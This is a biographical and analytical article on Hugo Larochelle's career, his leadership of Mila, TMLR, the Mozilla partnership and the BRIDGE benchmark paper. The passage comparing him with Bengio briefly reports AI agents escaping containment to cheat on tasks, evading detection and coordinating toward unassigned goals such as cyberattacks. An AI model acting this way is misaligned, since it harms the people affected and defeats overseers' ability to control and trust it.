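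Others had tried prompts of this size before the 2024 paper. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) tested 22 prompt sizes, from 0 to 2,000 examples, and recorded which gave the best score on each dataset. Limited computing resources kept the tests from going beyond 2,000. Later researchers adopted the term "many-shot" in work on designing molecules and on using language models as evaluators, and *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work of both kinds.

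### CIFAR and the AI chair

One of the two roles Larochelle has had at CIFAR is in Learning in Machines and Brains, a long-running research programme that Bengio co-directed. Larochelle was its associate director in 2018 and is now an associate fellow and a member of its advisory committee.

The other is a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position meant to attract AI researchers to Canada and keep them there. CIFAR now dates his to 2018, but its profile of him from his Google DeepMind years, in both English and French, mentions only the programme, not the chair. The 2018 date is almost certainly right, because CIFAR (2018) announced the first 29 chairs on 3 December of that year, and McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* names him as one of them. The PNR's *At the forefront of AI with Hugo Larochelle, Research Scientist @ Google* (2022) and a Mila profile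 from after the merger also call him a chair. CIFAR most likely left it off the older profile.

Larochelle held a chair funded by the Canadian government while he worked at Google. The rules allowed this, since chairs had to be nominated by one of the three national AI institutes and affiliated with it. He was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal, and Mila listed him as a "core industry member".

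Six of the 14 people Mila nominated in 2018, including Larochelle, also worked for a company. Four of the six were associate professors. Only Larochelle and his Google Brain colleague Marc Bellemare had no university post beyond an adjunct one, so Mila's description of all 14 as "university researchers" is somewhat inaccurate. A later group also included researchers based at Google Brain and Microsoft Research (CIFAR, 2019).

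The programme's first $30 million averages just over $1 million per chair, but that figure may not apply to someone with a Google salary. The case for including him is probably that the chair tied an industrial researcher to Mila and its students. But he already lived in Montreal and had a well-paid job there, so he probably did not need a chair to stay.

At the event where CIFAR announced the chairs, Larochelle said that a field so dependent on experiments will inevitably overrate some results, so researchers must make sure others can reproduce their work (Research Money, *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*). He wanted them to think of research "not as individual ideas but as goals that we set collectively". He had already made students at Sherbrooke reproduce published results as coursework. He then worked on reproducibility at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and co-wrote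 the report on its 2019 reproducibility programme, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, with Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021).

### Conference boards and TMLR

Larochelle has served on the boards of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences. Most important papers in the field appear at conferences like these rather than in journals. Thousands of papers arrive by a fixed deadline, and reviewers have a few weeks to judge whether each one is correct and important enough to accept. Researchers whose papers are rejected often wait months to submit them to the next conference.

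Larochelle, Raia Hadsell of DeepMind and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University founded Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) as an alternative to the big conferences. They were unhappy with the conferences' slow turnaround and exclusivity, and with review systems that were increasingly overloaded as the field grew. They announced the journal at NeurIPS in late 2021 and opened it to submissions in March 2022.

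Authors can submit to TMLR at almost any time of year, and they discuss the paper with reviewers on a public website, with both sides anonymous to each other. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, acceptance depends on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would be interested, so a modest but sound result can be accepted. All accepted papers are published, but editors can also recognize the more important ones with a "featured" certification, which Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) compare in *TMLR is now accepting submissions* to a talk at a top conference.

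They also limited the workload. With more than 150 action editors, who handle the papers, and over 1,500 reviewers, they could take 150 submissions a month, and they said they would temporarily close submissions rather than give anyone more papers to review. By the end of 2024, the journal was receiving submissions at about that rate but had 418 action editors, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* by Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024). It published 908 papers that year, compared with 550 in 2023. The 2024 total is around half of a year's submissions, so the journal does not accept everything, despite its lower bar for importance.

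In October 2025 TMLR joined a scheme that lets researchers present their journal papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which suggests that it now complements the conferences more than it competes with them. Larochelle was the last founding editor-in-chief to step down, at the end of 2025. He remains on TMLR's advisory board.

### Leaving Google

While Larochelle was building an open journal, companies were becoming more guarded about their research. In *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) traces the change to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which showed how much money there was in selling models. Google DeepMind still published research after that, including the many-shot paper. But in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation,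 warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

Larochelle told Hemmadi in November 2025 that Google had grown more resistant to publishing its research and to working with universities. He called this a "misalignment" with his interest in open scientific exchange, and it was part of the reason he moved to Mila. He said the change was understandable given the growing commercial competition in AI. He also credited the labs of Google, Meta and other companies with bringing researchers to Montreal or keeping them there.

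## Scientific director of Mila since September 2025

### Succession

Yoshua Bengio stepped down as scientific director on 28 March 2025. Mila announced that day, in *Transition in Mila's Scientific Direction* (2025), that he would take the new position of founder and scientific advisor, and that Laurent Charlin of the business school HEC Montréal would immediately become interim scientific director. Larochelle succeeded Charlin on 2 September 2025. BetaKit later dated Charlin's start to May, and Mila's own impact report, *Leading in a New Era*, dated it to April, but the announcement is better evidence because Mila issued it on the day of the change.

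Bengio said his new research on AI safety took a great deal of time and was hard to combine with the job's administrative work. He launched LawZero in June. He stayed at Mila, where he continued to supervise dozens of graduate students and kept his seat on the Scientific Council. Larochelle, his former student, became the council's chair when he took over as scientific director.

A committee of seven ran the search for a permanent director. It was to consider Mila's faculty first and look outside only if necessary. In *Hugo Larochelle becomes the new Scientific Director of Mila*, Mila (2025) said that the board and the Scientific Council had appointed the committee, but did not say which phase of the search had led to Larochelle. He did not fit clearly into either phase, since he came from Google but had long been affiliated with Mila.

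### Powers of the post

The scientific director chairs the Scientific Council and sets the strategic direction of Mila's research. According to Hemmadi, he also decides who can be affiliated with the institute, encourages its researchers to work together, helps with fundraising and has a say in its startup programmes.

Deciding on affiliation is probably the most important of these powers. Professors at Mila hold their posts at universities and largely choose their own research, so a director has more influence over who joins than over what they do afterwards. Mila is making many of these decisions as it grows. In October 2025 it had 197 faculty members, and it had taken in 42 new ones over the previous year. Larochelle brought from Google a preference for nudging researchers, which suits a job where he can't give them orders.

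Valérie Pisano, the president and CEO, runs the organisation and deals with governments and partners. In September 2026, for example, she confirmed that Mila was negotiating new funding from the federal government, which had made it responsible for the open-source part of Canada's AI strategy. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, would say only that the sum was "in the tens of millions", as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*. The Quebec government had given Mila $36 million in February to sustain its research.

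The division is not strict. Larochelle helps raise money, and he and Pisano signed the foreword to the impact report with the chairman of the board. He also has to speak for the institute in public and advise policymakers, which Bengio did often. He told Hemmadi in November 2025 that he was getting more comfortable with this: "I'll go where I'm invited, and I'll try to answer these questions."

### "AI and x"

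Larochelle is encouraging Mila's professors and students to do more of what he calls "AI and x", where x is another field, such as ecology, chemistry or medicine. He believes innovation comes from bringing together people with different expertise. He also thinks AI is much easier to use now than when he was a student. A researcher can often make a lot of progress by collecting specialised data, on trees or proteins for example, and feeding it into an existing system.

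The approach continues what he did at Google, where his team had worked in recent years on environmental problems such as estimating the energy output of rooftop solar panels, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*. Amii, Mila's counterpart in Edmonton, has taken a similar approach, creating 20 faculty positions with the University of Alberta for researchers who apply AI to fields like health and energy. Three of the six strategic priorities on Mila's website (health; environment and energy; and AI for science) are "AI and x" in Larochelle's sense. The others are responsible AI, language and image, and robotics.

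His own example is a project with Mélisande Teng, a PhD student, and Etienne Laliberté, an ecologist at the Université de Montréal. They have worked on vision models that use drone footage to estimate how many trees of each species a forest has. The models could be used to check forests planted to absorb carbon, a business with a fraud problem. Larochelle argues that better monitoring would make these projects more credible and so attract more money. A tree count would expose a project that planted fewer trees than it promised, but not one whose trees would have grown there anyway, which is a separate problem with carbon credits.

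The technical task is to outline the crown of each tree. *Bringing SAM to New Heights*, a paper listed on Larochelle's Mila profile, compares ways of doing this in boreal plantations, temperate forests and tropical forests. SAM, the Segment Anything Model, is a large general-purpose model that outlines objects in images. Used without modification, it did no better than a customised Mask R-CNN, an older type of network, even with carefully designed prompts.

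Training SAM further on the task looked more promising, as did adding the height of the forest's surface at each point, which software can compute from the same drone photographs at no extra cost. Height helps because two neighbouring crowns of the same green can merge in a photograph, while the surface usually dips between them. BalSAM, the model that combines SAM with height data, showed the most potential in plantations, the kind of forest that carbon projects create. SAM was a good starting point, but the researchers still had to adapt it, which somewhat qualifies Larochelle's remark about how easy AI has become to use.

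### Startups, industry's gaps and his company roles

Laliberté used Mila's entrepreneurship programme to launch Rubisco AI, a startup that sells the forest-monitoring technology. Larochelle would like to see more companies of this kind. When he took office, he told BetaKit that his priorities were to maintain the quality of Mila's research, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support the founding of companies. He thought Mila could do more and should be ambitious. It had already supported 12 new startups in the past year, bringing the total founded by its researchers to 53.

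He also expects people from the big companies' labs to strengthen local firms. He cited Joelle Pineau, who went from Meta to the Toronto company Cohere, and Marc Bellemare, his former colleague at Google Brain, who co-founded the pharmaceutical AI startup Reliant AI in Montreal.

Larochelle defends university research by pointing to work that industry leaves undone. Many industrial labs concentrate on scaling up the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, and turning it into products. He named two basic problems that get less attention: training AI with much less energy and building systems that can learn continually. The weights of today's language models normally stay fixed after training, so new information has to come through the prompt or another round of training. He also thinks non-profit and university labs can work on problems in health care and the environment that may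 not become big business soon.

Since then, investors have put money into the second of these problems. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes Adaption Labs, a San Francisco company that Hooker founded with Sudip Roy. It is trying to build models that learn continuously and need less computing power. One of its methods keeps the main model's weights fixed and adds small adapters, each trained separately on a small dataset. The system picks an adapter to suit the question. Kahn mentions two other new companies, Core Automation and Ineffable Intelligence, whose work could also lead to continual learning. This investment makes it harder to defend academic work on the problem by saying that industry neglects it. A better defence is that academics can publish their findings, while startups have reasons to keep theirs secret.

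Larochelle is also Scientific Lead at Adaption Labs. Mila's profile of him discloses this role and his advisory work for two other startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. The Adaption Labs role fits his earlier research with Sachin Ravi, which was also about getting a network to adapt quickly to a new task. He therefore works for a private company on a problem that he has publicly recommended to academics. Mozilla, a partner of Mila, is also an investor in Adaption Labs through its investment arm, Mozilla Ventures. These connections are not evidence that either job has influenced decisions in the other.

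### The Mozilla partnership

On 26 March 2026, Mila and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, announced a partnership on open-source AI. People can typically download, modify and run open-source models themselves. Mila (2026) said in *Mila and Mozilla Join Forces to Open the Future of AI to All* that the partnership aims to reduce dependence on closed systems. Mozilla provided engineering help and an initial C$1 million for the first project, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*.

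That project is about memory for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Pisano said that many people find it hard to switch language models because they lose the context built up in their conversations. Mila and Mozilla want to build an open-source tool that lets users take this context with them.

In principle, such a tool could keep the memory in a store the user controls, search it for relevant passages whenever the user asks something, and send those passages to whichever model the user has chosen. The user could then switch models easily. Privacy is harder to protect, because a company running a closed model would still receive the passages.

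The partners announced a much larger project on 17 September 2026. They plan a free package that a small business, hospital or charity could install and run on its own machines. Mozilla describes an open standard, which would let users swap any component for a better one, and a working system built to that standard. A small manufacturer, for instance, could use an assistant to search its manuals and old project files without the data leaving the company. Mozilla thinks installation is the bottleneck because its own survey work found that 79% of developers who add AI features use open models, but only 53% of teams reach production.

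Mila leads the technical work. Mozilla is investing an initial C$5 million and the Montreal computing company Hypertec C$1 million, and the partners expect to publish technical standards within six months, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses*. The budget is tiny by the standards of AI companies, but the project is trying to make models that others have released easier to use, not to train a leading model.

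Pisano spoke for Mila on both occasions, and the March announcement does not mention Larochelle, so it would be a mistake to present the partnership as his own. He may well have been involved, since as scientific director he is responsible for the direction of Mila's research. The partnership also fits his support for openness, although he has mostly argued that researchers should publish their results and make them reproducible, while Mila and Mozilla are concerned with who controls the software.

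### Public statements on risk

Larochelle first spoke about risk as scientific director in September 2025, when he briefly told BetaKit that he was "vigilant" about some aspects of AI, but that the technology was ready for businesses to adopt widely. He welcomed the federal government's new interest in promoting adoption and called AI "a key for bringing more intelligence into our economy".

He was more specific on 6 November 2025, in a keynote on Parliament Hill at a conference on AI and journalism. According to World Press Freedom Canada (2025), which organised the conference, his main advice was that journalists should treat AI like an intern, who can be useful but needs training, guidance and a lot of fact-checking. He said AI still made things up and was bad at judging which online sources to trust. One system had taken a satirical article from The Onion for real news. Because AI needs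 such close supervision, he expected it to assist journalists more than replace them.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Supervision guarantees work for the supervisors, but one editor might check the output of several AI systems, and a newsroom could then hire fewer human interns. The argument also depends on AI continuing to need as much checking as it did in 2025.

He also described two threats to the news business. The first is a "zero-click future", in which search engines summarise the news on their own pages and fewer readers click through to news sites. Publishers would then lose advertising and subscription revenue even though they paid for the reporting. Larochelle called this a legitimate concern if all the money goes to summarising, which is the easier task.

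The second is the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated. Warnings about deepfakes can add to this problem by making the public more suspicious of real evidence as well as fakes. Larochelle's remedy was broad AI literacy. That should help, but a well-informed viewer still needs some way to establish where a recording came from.

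In a September 2026 interview, according to the podcast host's summary, he discussed independent evaluators inside large AI laboratories and the monitoring of autonomous agents. This goes beyond the advice to treat AI like an intern. An editor can correct a bad draft before publication, but an agent may already have acted by the time anyone checks its work. The summary leaves open how much power he would give the evaluators, including whether they could stop a release.

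One of his recent papers, also on safety, presents REPO, a method for making language models less likely to produce toxic text. Earlier methods taught models to avoid such text but left their representations of it in place, so clever prompts or a little retraining could bring it back. REPO instead pushes the representations of toxic continuations towards those of harmless ones. In the researchers' tests, it resisted attacks that defeated earlier methods.

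### Comparison with Bengio

Bengio has warned of a much larger danger. According to Fortune (2026), he has feared for the past several years that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence, particularly if they deceive people and try to preserve themselves. He has said that autonomous agents pose "catastrophic" risks if companies develop them irresponsibly.

LawZero, Bengio's attempt at a technical answer, aims to build an AI that is honest by design and can act as a guardrail for other systems. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Mila says it led LawZero's launch in Canada, so Larochelle's institute supports the work even though Bengio directs it. Leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match, so a safe alternative could arrive too late to matter.

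In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. But at the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, he said that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness among the new findings. By September he was writing about actual incidents. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

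Larochelle's statements from 2025 are clearly milder than Bengio's, but some of the difference comes from the occasion. Larochelle was speaking to a business reporter about his new job and to journalists about journalism, while Bengio was explaining why he had changed his career. Larochelle's remarks neither endorse nor contradict the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The two differ most clearly in emphasis, as Larochelle promotes wide adoption with human checking, whereas Bengio works mainly on preventing severe harm. By September 2026 they had moved closer on agents, at least in subject matter. Independent evaluators and a monitoring AI would also work well together, since someone has to test whether the monitor is reliable.

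### BRIDGE

A percentage on a benchmark is hard to interpret as a measure of what an AI system can do, so the evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This requires skilled people to do the tasks and time themselves. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates those times from the models' successes and failures. Larochelle is the last of its six authors.

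The method has three steps:

1. Collect results from many models on many tasks, each marked simply as success or failure.
2. Find the ability θ of each model, and the difficulty b and discrimination a of each task, that best explain the results. Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones.
3. Use tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes.

The second step comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions. It assumes that

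chance of success = s(a(θ − b))

where s again squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. For the third step, Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 tasks and found that difficulty rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26.

If a task of difficulty 0 takes a person 10 minutes, a task of difficulty 3 takes 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes. A model of ability 3 will complete it half the time, so the model's time horizon is just under two hours. On a 51-minute task, which has difficulty 2, the same model would succeed 82% of the time if the discrimination is 1.5.

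Liu and colleagues checked the predictions on tasks they had not used for the conversion. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the time the first human solver took. These predictions were better than the estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave from the task descriptions, although the test left out challenges that no model had solved. When the researchers repeated the analysis with half of the results deleted, the order of the tasks by difficulty hardly changed.

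They found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every six months, close to METR's figure of seven. It had reached roughly two hours with the best models of late 2025. If the trend held, it would reach about eight hours, a full working day, a year later. Tasks had to be much shorter, mostly under an hour, for the models to have an 80% chance of success. This matters for Larochelle's comparison with an intern because longer tasks usually take longer to check, and a system that fails one time in five still needs checking.

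Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as independent validation of METR's trend. They estimated the models' abilities without timing anyone, but they converted those abilities into hours using METR's human completion times. Any bias in those times would carry over into the new estimates, so their agreement with METR's trend is better evidence that the method works than that the trend is right.
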